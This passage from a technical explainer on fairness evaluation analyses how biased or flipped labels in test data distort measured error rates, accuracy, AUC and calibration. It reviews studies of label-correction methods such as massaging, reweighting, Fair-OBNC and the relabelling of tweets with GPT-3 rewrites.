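For group B, a more ordinary model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 accepts 320 of the 400 recorded positives, so its measured true positive rate is still 0.8. Among the 600 recorded negatives, it accepts 50 of the 500 unqualified people and 80 of the 100 qualified people with flipped labels. Its measured false positive rate is therefore 130/600, or 0.217, more than double the true one.

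Biologists have a similar problem with proteins. A laboratory test can confirm that a protein has some function, but a failed test does not prove that it lacks it. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, work out how to score a model when some cases are confirmed positives and the rest are unlabelled. The true positive rate can come straight from the confirmed cases, but the false positive rate needs correcting. Rearranged for recorded negatives, the correction is

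$$u = \frac{\widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}} - \beta t}{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1/6$, this turns 0.217 back into 0.10. The hiring company could not calculate this from its files alone, because $\beta$ depends on the unknown flip rate.

A gap can also appear when both groups have the same flip rate. Testers often choose the true and false positive rates because these do not depend on how common positives are. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that they can depend on it if the reference labels contain errors. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and managers reject 20% of the qualified people in each, but half of group A is qualified compared with a fifth of group B. A perfect model would have a measured false positive rate of 100/600, or 16.7%, in group A and 40/840, or 4.8%, in group B. The predictive equality gap would be 11.9 points,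 although neither the managers nor the model had treated equally qualified people differently by group.

### When flips are not random

The formulas give the wrong measured rates for the copying model. Its true rates in group B are $t = 0.8$ and $u = 0$, so the formulas predict a measured true positive rate of 0.8 and a measured false positive rate of 0.133. The actual measured rates are 1 and 0, because the people the model wrongly rejects are exactly those with flipped labels.

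On held-out data, a model can match the flips this well only if they follow a pattern in the features, such as career breaks.

To allow for such patterns when only positives are flipped, split a group's true positives into those with a recorded yes, whom the model accepts at rate $t_r$, and hidden positives with a recorded no, whom it accepts at rate $t_h$. Then

$$t = (1-f)\,t_r + f\,t_h, \qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}} = t_r, \qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}} = \beta t_h + (1-\beta)\,u.$$

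The measured true positive rate is too high if the model accepts hidden positives less often than recorded ones. The measured false positive rate is too high if it accepts hidden positives more often than true negatives.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example of the same effect. A fifth of the patients are infected, and the reference test misses half of them but gives no false positives. A new test detects 80% of infections. If the two tests err independently, comparing the new test with the reference gives the correct true positive rate, 80%. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate rises to 96%. The equations above imply that the new test then detects only 64% of the infections that the reference missed.

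Fogliato and colleagues examined how biased test labels affect the measured error rates of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Measured against rearrests, its false positive rate for white defendants was 0.23 and its false negative rate was 0.48. They supposed that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. If COMPAS had rated fewer than 23% of these hidden reoffenders as high risk, its true false positive rate would be above 0.23. If it had rated more than 52% of them as high risk, its true false negative rate would be below 0.48. They consider the second case unlikely, because COMPAS would have to rate hidden reoffenders as high risk more often than recorded ones.

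Wang and colleagues start from nearly the opposite assumption. In their derivation, the prediction is related to the true label only through the recorded one. They consider a model whose true and false positive rates are equal across groups on the recorded labels, and show that its true positive rates on the true labels differ by

$$\lvert \widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}} - \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}} \rvert \times \lvert f_A - f_B \rvert.$$

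For the copying model this is 1 × 0.2, which matches the 20-point gap in the table. So the more closely such a model agrees with the records, the more unfair it is. But the underlying formula gives the perfect model a true positive rate of 0.83 in group B instead of 1. Wang and colleagues justify their assumption by saying that the model learned only from recorded labels, but a model trained on those labels can still average out random errors. Their result is best read as describing models that have learned the pattern of discrimination.

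### How the direction of the bias matters

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues injected two kinds of bias into their data, and the formulas give different predictions for each.

Their Positive Bias affects one group. Each member's label becomes positive with a probability equal to the chosen noise rate, so some true negatives are recorded as positives and no other labels change. In the formulas, $f = 0$ and therefore $\beta = 0$. The recorded negatives are a random sample of the true negatives, so the measured false positive rate is unchanged in expectation. A given model should therefore have the same predictive equality gap on the biased and clean test sets, apart from the extra sampling error from having fewer negatives. The equal opportunity gap can change because the recorded positives now include some true negatives. For example, if the affected group has a base rate of 0.5, a noise rate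 of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a true positive rate of 0.8 would be measured as 0.683.

Balanced Bias does the same to one group and also flips the other group's positive labels to negative with the same probability. That second group then has qualified people among its recorded negatives. At a base rate of 0.5 and a flip rate of 0.2, its measured false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.217, as in group B above.

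This can reverse the order of two models. Suppose group A gains positive labels, group B loses them, and both have a base rate of 0.5:

| Model | A: true FPR | B: true TPR | B: true FPR | B: measured FPR | True predictive equality gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Corrected | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.217 | 0 | 0.117 |

The correction has closed the true gap, but on the biased test set it appears to have created one.

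Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) support this analysis in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, which studies the reverse case, whether a fairness rule enforced on biased training data still holds on unbiased data. In their mathematical model, a firm accepts everyone above a score threshold, and labels are equally likely to be flipped at every score. They prove that when some of the disadvantaged group's positives are labeled negative, rules requiring demographic parity or equal true positive rates still hold on the true labels, but a rule requiring equal false positive rates does not. When some of the advantaged group's negatives are labeled positive, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold, but equal true positive rates generally do not.

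They explain that the true positive rate stays the same because random flips remove the same fraction of qualified people above the threshold as in the group overall. The false positive rate rises because the flips add qualified people to the recorded negatives, and a good model accepts most of them.

They also tested the rules on census data from the Adult dataset, where women are the disadvantaged group, and on German credit data, where people under 30 are. The figures below are the slopes of straight lines fitted to each rule's violation as the bias increased. A slope near zero means the violation barely changed.

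| Dataset | Fairness rule | Disadvantaged group's positives flipped | Advantaged group's negatives flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Adult | Equal true positive rates | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.572 |
| Adult | Equal false positive rates | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.101 |
| German | Demographic parity | −0.015 | −0.005 | 0.027 |
| German | Equal true positive rates | 0.068 | 0.007 | 0.144 |
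| German | Equal false positive rates | 0.187 | 0.003 | 0.350 |

The results mostly fit the theory. The exception is the German data with the advantaged group's negative labels flipped, where true positive rates stayed equal although the theory predicted they would not. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that this dataset has few unqualified people over 30 whose labels could flip, and that the true positive rates were already close to 1.

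Biased labels may leave people worse off even under a rule that keeps the gap between groups at zero. In the mathematical model, bias against the disadvantaged group raises the acceptance threshold for both groups under all three rules, so qualified people in each group lose out.

The equal opportunity gap is a good score to use when discrimination consists of denying positive labels to qualified people, provided the labels are flipped at random. Damage from biased training is also likely to appear in this score. When Ceccon and colleagues flipped the disadvantaged group's positive labels in training data, that group's true positive rate fell most. At a flip rate of 20%, the group had a higher true positive rate when it was left out of the training data than when it was included.

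The direction of the label errors affects other scores too. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in images and are scored by how well their outlines overlap the labelled ones. The researchers distorted one subgroup's labelled outlines to simulate label bias. In one comparison with oversized outlines, the measured gap between subgroups was 8.28, while the true gap was 1.65. When the outlines were too small, the measured gap was smaller than the true gap. The researchers call this a "biased ruler effect" and warn that closing the measured gap could increase the real bias.

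### What a correct correction costs in accuracy

Measured accuracy counts every flipped case the wrong way round. With $c$ flipped cases predicted truly and $w$ predicted wrongly among $N$ test cases,

$$\text{true accuracy} - \text{measured accuracy} = \frac{c - w}{N}.$$

This holds whether or not the flips are random. The perfect model's measured accuracy is 5 percentage points (100/2,000) below its true accuracy, and the copying model's is 5 points above. A model that accepts 80 of the 100 flipped people and rejects the other 20 has a measured accuracy 3 points below its true accuracy.

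Biased test labels can make the more accurate of two models look less accurate. Suppose a test set of 2,000 people includes 100 whose labels were wrongly flipped from "accept" to "reject". The uncorrected model accepts 50 of these 100 people, the corrected model accepts 80, and their other predictions are identical. The corrected model gets 30 more people right, so its true accuracy is 1.5 points higher, but its accuracy measured against the biased labels is 1.5 points lower. A company that would accept a loss of at most one point would therefore reject the more accurate model.

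In this example, the flipped labels can explain an accuracy loss of at most 5 points, because they make up 5% of the test set. Any larger loss must include new mistakes on people whose recorded labels were right. It also helps to check accuracy in each group. A correct correction should lose measured accuracy by accepting people in group B with a recorded no. If accuracy falls in group A, where the labels are right, the model has really become less accurate for that group.

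A drop in measured accuracy of the expected size does not show that the correction worked. If the 30 additional people the corrected model accepted from group B had been unqualified instead of qualified, measured accuracy would still have fallen by 1.5 points, and true accuracy would have fallen by the same amount.

Measured accuracy also can't be relied on to select the better model, even when labels flip at random. Imagine 100 people in group B with the same profile, of whom 60 are qualified and 48 have a recorded yes. Accepting them all is right 60% of the time, but its measured accuracy is 48%, lower than the 52% for rejecting them all. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the most accurate possible classifier stays the same if each person's label is equally likely to flip in either direction, with a probability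 below one half. Discrimination rarely meets that condition, since it usually denies positive labels to one group or gives extra ones to another.

### AUC within one group and across groups

AUC behaves better than accuracy, provided the tester calculates it separately for each group. The 2015 paper by Menon and colleagues proves that if flips depend only on the true class,

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{AUC}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathrm{AUC} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

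In group B, where $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1/6$, a perfect ranking has a measured AUC of 0.917. True AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 become 0.79 and 0.75. The scores are lower and closer together, but the better model still scores higher as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, so the tester can rank the models without knowing the flip rates.

The same is true of balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Menon and colleagues show that no other weighting of those two rates has this property under every form of class-dependent noise.

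Label bias therefore does not always explain a worse score. If the flips are random and a correction lowers the AUC within group B on a large enough test set, the corrected model does rank that group's members less well. This conclusion no longer holds if the flips follow a pattern. The copying model, for example, has a measured AUC of 1 in group B but a true AUC of 0.9. Fogliato and colleagues explain that, with patterned flips, the more hidden positives have high scores, the higher the true AUC is relative to the measured one.

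The guarantee no longer holds when the groups are pooled, even if the flips are random within each group. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and each person has a 50% chance of being qualified in group A and a 60% chance in group B. The best available ranking puts group B above group A and has an AUC of 0.55 on the true labels. If 20% of the qualified people in group B are recorded as unqualified, only 48% of the group has a recorded yes. On the recorded labels, the best ranking's AUC falls to 0.49, while the reverse ranking scores 0.51 despite being worse on the true labels.

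The 2016 paper by Menon and colleagues gives conditions under which label errors that vary from person to person preserve the best ranking. Roughly, a person's chance of being mislabeled must depend on the score that ranks people by their chance of being qualified, and errors must be most common in borderline cases. Group-dependent bias violates the first condition, because two people with the same chance of being qualified can have different chances of being mislabeled.

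Separate AUCs for women and men don't measure how the two groups rank against each other. A model could subtract the same amount from every woman's score without changing either AUC, even if every qualified woman ended up below every unqualified man. Studies that report separate AUCs therefore also need to report a score that compares the groups.

### Enforcing fairness on biased labels

Some companies use risk scores without turning them into a yes or no. A common fairness requirement for such scores is group sufficiency, which means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of a positive label in every group. In *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) prove that meeting this requirement on biased labels generally makes the scores miscalibrated between groups on the true labels.

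The example above shows why. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.48 to anyone with a 48% chance of a recorded yes, whichever group they are in. In group A, where the labels are right, 48% of the people with this score are qualified. In group B, 0.48/0.8, or 60%, are qualified. People with the same score are therefore more likely to be qualified if they are in group B, but the recorded labels show no difference.

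Their theorem splits the true gap into a part from unequal calibration on the recorded labels and a part from differences in the groups' flip rates. Removing the first part leaves the second, except where different errors cancel out. For example, if group B had flip rates of 20% in both directions and group A had none, a score of 0.5 would mean the same thing in both groups, but other scores would not. If the flip rates are equal across groups, equal calibration (sufficiency) on the recorded labels implies equal calibration on the true ones. The proof assumes that labels flip at random within each group and class.

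Ordinary training tends to produce scores that satisfy sufficiency on the recorded labels, so an uncorrected model is likely to pass this check. A properly corrected model may fail it, because if it gives people in group B their true score of 0.60, only 48% of them will have a recorded yes, and its scores for that group will look too high.

Enforcing equal error rates on biased labels can do direct harm. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in the Adult data, in both directions, and left the men's labels unchanged. They trained one model without a fairness rule and another that had to have equal true positive rates for women and men. The rule lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men, and it raised the men's false positive rate from 46.8% to 84.3%.

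### Which scores to trust

The table below assumes that labels are flipped at random within each group and class, and that the model does better than chance. If the model has learned the pattern of the flips, only the first row is reliable.

| Score on the biased test set | Disadvantaged group's positives recorded as negative | Favoured group's negatives recorded as positive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
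| Demographic parity gap | Correct, but ignores real differences in qualifications | Correct, with the same limitation | Correct, with the same limitation |
| Equal opportunity gap | Correct in expectation | Unreliable: the favoured group's true positive rate looks too low | Unreliable |
| Predictive equality gap | Unreliable: the disadvantaged group's false positive rate looks too high | Correct in expectation | Unreliable |
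| Equalized odds gap | Unreliable, because it includes the false positive rates | Unreliable, because it includes the true positive rates | Unreliable |
| Accuracy | Can favour the worse model | Can favour the worse model | Can favour the worse model |
| AUC or balanced error within one group | Ranks models correctly, but differences look too small in the disadvantaged group | Ranks models correctly, but differences look too small in the favoured group | Ranks models correctly, but differences look too small in both groups |
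| AUC across pooled groups | Can favour the worse model | Can favour the worse model | Can favour the worse model |
| Calibration by group | Makes the disadvantaged group look less qualified at a given score | Makes the favoured group look more qualified at a given score | Distorts both groups |

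## Running the comparison on biased test data

The hiring company can run the comparison using only its old files. It splits them into a training part and a test part, corrects the labels in the training part, and trains the same algorithm twice, once on the recorded labels and once on the corrected ones. It then scores both models on the test part, leaving the labels there uncorrected, and repeats the process with different splits and assumed flip rates. The steps are simple, but each has a mistake that is easy to make and hard to spot in the results.

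### Splitting and correcting

The company should set the test files aside before anyone changes a label. Splitting the files within each combination of group and recorded label, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues did in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), helps give the training and test sets the same mix of groups and labels. Even then, rates measured on a small test set are imprecise. If the company tests on 30% of its 200 applicants, the test set includes 30 women, of whom 10 or 11 have a recorded yes. Changing the prediction for one of those 10 or 11 moves the women's measured true positive rate by 9 or 10 percentage points.

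The common mistake is to correct the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. The test labels are then corrected too, so a model trained on corrected labels scores higher for reproducing the corrections. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, describe a benchmarking tool, FairPrep, that corrects the data before splitting it. One method in the tool, which learns a new representation of the data, changed all 300 negative labels in a German credit dataset to positive. A test set drawn from that data would contain no negatives, so a model that approved everyone would score 100%. Oldfield and colleagues reported predictions only for reweighting, where splitting late does less damage because the labels stay the same, although the test labels still affect the weights.

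In their experiments on massaging and reweighting, Kamiran and Calders rightly split the data before correcting it. They divided each dataset into ten parts, corrected and trained on nine, and predicted the labels of the untouched tenth. They repeated this ten times, redoing the correction each time, so that every person was in the test part once. They left the test labels as recorded because any alternative would require an assumption about who was mislabelled, and would favour correction methods based on the same assumption.

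The procedure should use only the training part to fit everything it learns from data, including a corrector's internal ranker or ensemble and the step that puts features on a common scale.

### Training and scoring both models

The two models should differ only in their labels or weights. If a tester corrects the labels and also drops the sex column from the corrected model, they cannot tell which change affected the result. On the Dutch census data, dropping the column halved the gap by itself. Kamiran and Calders ran their tests with and without sex available at prediction time, but never mixed the two in one comparison.

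Most software turns scores into decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, and many experiments leave it there, but the cut-off can decide the result. When Sulaiman and Roy compared GFLC with Fair-OBNC at 5% noise, Fair-OBNC's equal opportunity gap was about 0.18 at a cut-off of 0.05, about 0.04 at 0.11, and near 0.18 again at 0.3, while GFLC's gap stayed around 0.05 throughout. A study with a single cut-off could have found the two methods about equally fair, or found Fair-OBNC's gap to be more than three times GFLC's.

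With a fixed cut-off, the two models may also accept different numbers of people. Suppose the uncorrected model scores 70 of the 200 applicants above 0.5 and the corrected model scores 110 above it. Some of the difference in the gaps then comes from accepting more people. If the company can interview 80 people, it should set each model's cut-off to accept 80. Kamiran and Calders likewise wanted to keep the overall share of positive predictions close to the share in the data, since banks and universities have a limited number of loans and places. The cut-off should come from the training data, because trying many on the test set and reporting the one with the smallest gap would favour whichever model has the more erratic scores.

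The tester should report each group's rates as well as the gaps between them, because a gap can close from either end.

### Repeating the test

The result of the comparison can vary from one split of the data to another. Ceccon and colleagues trained their models ten times at each flip rate and tested whether the results differed from those at a flip rate of zero. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets for each condition. In each dataset, they trained the uncorrected and reweighted models on the same people and recorded the difference between the two, which removes the chance variation that affects both. Because even negligible differences become statistically significant with so many repetitions, Ionescu and colleagues judged the results by size. If a company repeatedly splits a single file, the splits share most of their people, so treating them as independent makes the result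 look more certain than it is.

A company that repeats the comparison over several flip rates cannot change the bias in its test files, so it varies the flip rate it assumes when correcting the training labels. An experimenter starts with labels assumed to be right, adds bias at several rates to both the training and test data, and can see how each corrector performs as the bias grows. Including a rate of zero is useful because it shows what each corrector does when no bias has been added.

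The usual mistake in experiments is to assume that the starting labels are clean. Sulaiman and Roy cite an average error rate of 3.4% in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. If a hiring file already records 15% of qualified women as unqualified, and an experimenter flips another 20% of the women's recorded positives, the true flip rate is 32%. The "clean" labels used to grade the result still have the original 15% flip rate.

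Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in the Fair-OBNC study, and Sulaiman and Roy, for GFLC, shuffled the age column. This equalises the two groups' fraud rates but doesn't correct any labels. It also removes every link between age and the other features, so a model trained without the age column could not treat the groups differently. In real files, however, a career break or a postcode would reveal a person's age group.

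### Six correctors on nine datasets

The most direct test of the question is the 2023 comparison by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which scored models on biased test labels and on clean ones. They took nine datasets from OpenML, a public repository, and assumed that the labels were right. Few of these datasets have anything to do with discrimination, so the researchers arbitrarily picked a two-valued feature as the sensitive attribute and one of the classes as the positive one. Seven of the nine were:

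| Dataset | Each row is | Rows | Positive share, protected group | Positive share, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ads | An image on a web page | 1,377 | 34% | 33% |
| bank | A bank customer | 15,111 | 24% | 43% |
| biodeg | A chemical compound | 1,055 | 5% | 39% |
| churn | A telephone customer | 2,121 | 21% | 37% |
| credit | A credit card applicant | 653 | 47% | 45% |
| monks1 | A case in an artificial logic puzzle | 556 | 49% | 51% |
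| phishing | A website | 11,055 | 59% | 49% |

The other two cover thyroid disease and votes in the US Congress.

They injected one of two biases into these. Positive Bias gives members of the protected group undeserved positive labels, and Balanced Bias also takes positive labels away from everyone else. They ran each of the six general correctors on the training labels, then trained a logistic regression with a cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected labels. For comparison, they trained the same algorithm on the uncorrected biased labels and on the original ones.

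The results are presented as plots of AUC against the predictive equality gap at each noise rate and described in words, so they mainly show which method did better, not by how much.

| Corrector | On the biased test set | On the clean test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering-based | About the same as no correction | About the same as no correction |
| Polishing labels | Small improvement, mainly in fairness | Slightly better balance of AUC and fairness |
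| Self-training | Small improvement, mainly in fairness | Slightly better balance of AUC and fairness |
| Clustering-based | Smallest gap, even at high noise rates, but a large loss of AUC | Much smaller gap, with lower AUC |
| Hybrid | Smaller gap at very little cost in AUC | Best at improving AUC and fairness together |

On the clean test set, Bayesian entropy correction had a low AUC and a small gap, which would mean that it traded predictive performance for fairness.

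On the biased test set, correcting the training labels reduced measured discrimination for several of the methods, and hybrid correction did so with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordering-based correction barely changed the results on either test set, even though it had the best reconstruction score.

Hybrid correction lowered AUC slightly on the biased test labels but raised it somewhat on the clean ones, so at least part of the apparent loss must have come from the test labels. Clustering lowered AUC on both, so its models did rank people less well. A company with only biased test labels would see a loss with either method and could not be sure whether its models had become worse at ranking people, although the size of the loss would be a hint.

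### Weaknesses of the 2023 comparison

Clustering may predict poorly despite its small gap. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that similar false positive rates count as fair even when they are high in both groups.

Under Balanced Bias, the small gap is suspicious for another reason. In the earlier example, this kind of bias raised the measured false positive rate of the group that lost positive labels from 0.10 to 0.217. To have no measured gap in that example, a model would have to accept 21.7% of the unqualified people in the favoured group, more than twice the true rate in the other group. A model can have no gap on both the biased and the true labels only if it accepts qualified and unqualified people in the disadvantaged group at the same rate, which makes its predictions useless for that group. The results under Positive Bias are easier to trust, because random flips in that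 direction leave the gap unchanged on average.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that all their fairness metrics led to the same conclusions, which is somewhat reassuring. But they show only this one, so readers can't check the agreement from the charts.

Because the groups were chosen arbitrarily, injecting "discrimination" into some datasets makes the recorded labels more equal before it makes them less equal. In the churn data, 21% of the protected group and 37% of the others have positive labels. Positive Bias at a rate of 20% raises the protected group's share to 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.2, or 37%, so the corrupted labels would satisfy demographic parity almost perfectly. The same thing happens at a rate of about 25% in the bank data and 36% in the data on chemicals. A conclusion about all nine datasets therefore combines cases in which the injected bias has opposite effects. Oliveira e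 Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such data may not resemble real problems, and that a cut-off of 0.5 is often unrealistic where discrimination matters. They suggest repeating the work on fairness benchmarks and at other cut-offs.

The experiments also used only one learning algorithm, logistic regression. It fits a few broad trends and is not very sensitive to individual labels, which may be why ordering-based correction made so little difference. A decision tree might have responded more, as decision trees did when Kamiran and Calders changed labels by massaging. The injected label flips were also random within each group, which makes them easier to correct than the decisions of managers who reject a particular kind of woman.

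The later tests of Fair-OBNC and GFLC used many cut-offs or configurations but scored the models only on clean labels, so they don't replicate the result on biased test data.

### Benchmarks with the recorded labels left in place

Older studies ran much the same comparison without naming it. They corrected the training part of a standard fairness dataset and tested on the recorded labels, which were the only ones available.

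Kamiran and Calders used American census data on 48,842 people, where the label is an income above $50,000 and men have a positive label 19.45 percentage points more often than women. Their exact figures are for preferential sampling, a method related to massaging that duplicates or removes borderline people's records without relabeling anyone. It reduced a decision tree's demographic parity gap from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. In their charts, massaging did about as well as preferential sampling and somewhat better than reweighting. On the Dutch census data and on data about crime in American communities, gaps that started at around 40 points also shrank considerably with little loss of accuracy.

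There is a way to judge whether a loss of 1.75 points is large. Imagine a model that matches every recorded label. To close a gap $d$ without changing the total number of positives, it must change as many predictions as massaging changes labels, $m$ in each group. Every change counts as an error, so measured accuracy falls by

$$\frac{2m}{n} = 2d \cdot \frac{n_0\, n_1}{n^2}.$$

With 16,192 women and 32,650 men, closing the whole gap of 19.45 points would lower accuracy by 8.6 points. At that rate, the tree's reduction of 13.2 points would have lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, but the actual drop was less than a third of that. Kamiran and Calders explain that when a method changes the least certain cases, some of the changes match the recorded label. The tree also kept most of its advantage over predicting a low income for everybody, which would be about 76% accurate.

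The census label, however, accurately records what people earned. Any discrimination happened in pay and promotion, and the true label is what a woman would have earned without it. A model that predicts this amount loses measured accuracy when it differs from the recorded label.

Jiang and Nachum tested their reweighting method on five datasets, again with the recorded labels. They used logistic regression and aimed for a different fairness criterion in each run. Their "violation" measure compares protected groups with the whole population, so the figures are not directly comparable with gaps between two groups.

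| Dataset | Error, uncorrected | Error, reweighted for demographic parity | Violation before and after | Error, reweighted for equal opportunity | Violation before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.41% | 9.63% | 0.035 → 0.006 | 9.48% | 0.145 → 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 31.49% | 35.44% | 0.205 → 0.016 | 33.63% | 0.237 → 0.077 |
| Communities and crime | 11.62% | 30.06% | 0.421 → 0.011 | 26.85% | 0.551 → 0.083 |
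| German credit | 24.85% | 25.15% | 0.077 → 0.014 | 25.45% | 0.112 → 0.066 |
| Adult (census) | 14.15% | 16.51% | 0.117 → 0.004 | 14.46% | 0.120 → 0.009 |

The fairness violation fell in every row, usually by a lot. Accuracy dropped modestly on the bank and census data, and on the census data it dropped much less when correcting for equal opportunity than for demographic parity.

On the communities data, however, the model reweighted for demographic parity did no better than a rule that calls every community low-crime. A community counts as high-crime if it is above the 70th percentile, so that rule is wrong about 30% of the time and has a violation of exactly zero. The reweighted model had an error of 30.06% and a violation of 0.011. Although this violation is one of the lowest in the table, it is hard to see the correction as successful.

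The German credit results show why one split is not enough. The error rates fit a test set of 330 people, in which case reweighting for demographic parity would have raised the number of mistakes from 82 (24.85%) to 83 (25.15%).

In 2025, Oldfield and colleagues reran Kamiran and Calders's version of reweighting on the census data at 99 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99. After reweighting, most fairness gaps stayed closer to zero across the range, and balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was similar to before. The replication is slightly flawed because FairPrep computes the weights before splitting the data, but it suggests that the older result didn't depend on a particular cut-off.

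Simulations by Ionescu and colleagues cast doubt on what such results mean. They generated data in which every label was accurate but one group had a higher rate of a condition, 13.5% compared with 10%. They then applied the same reweighting, which roughly halved the demographic parity gap, from 4.1 to 2.1 points, and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A tester would consider this a success, even though there was no label bias to correct.

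Reweighting raised the miss rate for the group with more cases. When that group was a fifth of the population, logistic regression missed 36.8% of the group's cases after reweighting, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The difference in miss rates between the groups narrowed from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more of this group's cases. The same happened with five other learning algorithms, to varying degrees.

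The weights pull each group's predictions towards the overall rate of positives, which is closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's predictions move further. In this simulation, the minority's log-odds shifted by −0.26, enough to lower a predicted probability from 0.55 to 0.49 and change the prediction from yes to no.

Ionescu and colleagues point out that the same weights could help if a group's recorded rate were low because its cases went undiagnosed. Postpartum depression may be an example, since women from ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened for it. The recorded labels look the same whether the group's rate is truly low or its cases were missed. A tester would therefore see a smaller gap at unchanged accuracy whether the weights corrected biased labels or harmfully distorted accurate ones.

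### Relabelled tweets

Annotators who label training data for toxic language detectors tend to mark harmless tweets in African American English as toxic, partly because they misread the dialect. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues worked with 86,000 labelled tweets. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite tweets in this dialect that were labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's training label to non-toxic, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

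The researchers left the test labels unchanged and compared training on the relabelled data with training on data filtered in several ways. They also ran each model on tweets by people who had reported their own race. Those tweets had no toxicity labels, so the last column of this table shows a demographic parity gap.

| Training data | F1 on recorded labels | False positive rate, African American English | Tweets flagged, white authors | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Gap |
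|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as recorded | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 points |
| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 points |
| Third left after removing easily predicted tweets | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 points |
| Third that a model found hardest to learn | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 points |
| All, relabelled | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 points |

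Relabelling had the lowest F1 on the recorded labels, and training on the hardest third had the highest. But on the score that needs no labels, relabelling reduced the gap between Black and white authors the most, while training on the hardest third barely changed it. Zhou and colleagues warn that their F1 scores are not fully reliable, because a model can score well by reproducing the bias in the test labels.

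The false positive rate can also miss errors, because it covers only tweets that the annotators marked as harmless. It leaves out the harmless tweets that they wrongly marked as toxic, which are probably the ones that a biased model is most likely to flag.

Zhou and colleagues note that using the gap between Black and white authors to measure bias assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. Some of the improvement may also be due to chance, since training on a random third of the data moved the gap by 0.4 points. The researchers regarded the experiment as a proof of concept and advised against using GPT-3's translations in practice. They recommended human-written translations and annotators who speak the dialect.

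## Checking the same models against less biased labels

A corrected model may score worse than an uncorrected one on biased test labels because the model is worse or because the labels are wrong. A tester who has better labels for the same people can find out which. The tester trains each model on the biased labels, saves its predictions for the test cases, and compares them first with the recorded labels and then with the better ones. If the models' ranking reverses, a tester using only the recorded labels would have picked the wrong model. In the 2023 comparison of six correctors, hybrid correction showed a mild form of this reversal. It lost a little AUC on the biased labels and gained some on the clean ones.

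A study must not use the better labels for training or tuning. The hiring company couldn't use them to choose a cut-off or an assumed flip rate, so a study that does gives its corrected model information that would not be available in practice.

### Where better labels come from

The easiest way to get less biased labels is to simulate the data, including both the true labels and the bias. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, warns that developers who do this are likely to build the same assumptions about discrimination into both the data and their method, which makes the method look better than it is. Simulated bias is also usually too simple, because researchers tend to change labels at random within the disadvantaged group, whereas real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics.

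Researchers can instead take real data whose labels they judge fair and add bias to a copy of those labels. This keeps the irregularities of real features. But the researchers still choose the form of the bias, and any unfairness already in the original labels is treated as correct.

Researchers can also test models on data from a less discriminatory period. Legast and colleagues cite *Discrimination Aware Decision Tree Learning*, by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010), as an example that uses census data from periods with different levels of bias, and as an early case of accuracy and fairness rising together. But a census taken years later covers different people in a different economy, so a model may do better or worse on it for reasons unrelated to discrimination. Legast and colleagues also warn that such data are more likely to contain other unwanted biases.

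Finally, researchers who know people's actual outcomes can ask survey volunteers to guess them, then use the guesses as biased labels and the outcomes as less biased ones. The bias in the guesses comes from real stereotypes, although the guesses are made by volunteers rather than by managers making decisions. The outcomes may also reflect unequal opportunities earlier in life.

### Simulated bias in recidivism data

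Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used fully simulated data and the COMPAS data on defendants. For COMPAS, they treated the two-year reoffending labels as correct and then generated a biased version, using a parameter to set how often the bias occurred. They also removed people from the test data until both groups had the same rate of reoffending.

They compared an ordinary classifier with three that took fairness into account. One used reweighting. The other two added a penalty during training, equal to the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities:

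$$C = (\bar{p}_{\text{protected}} - \bar{p}_{\text{unprotected}})^2.$$

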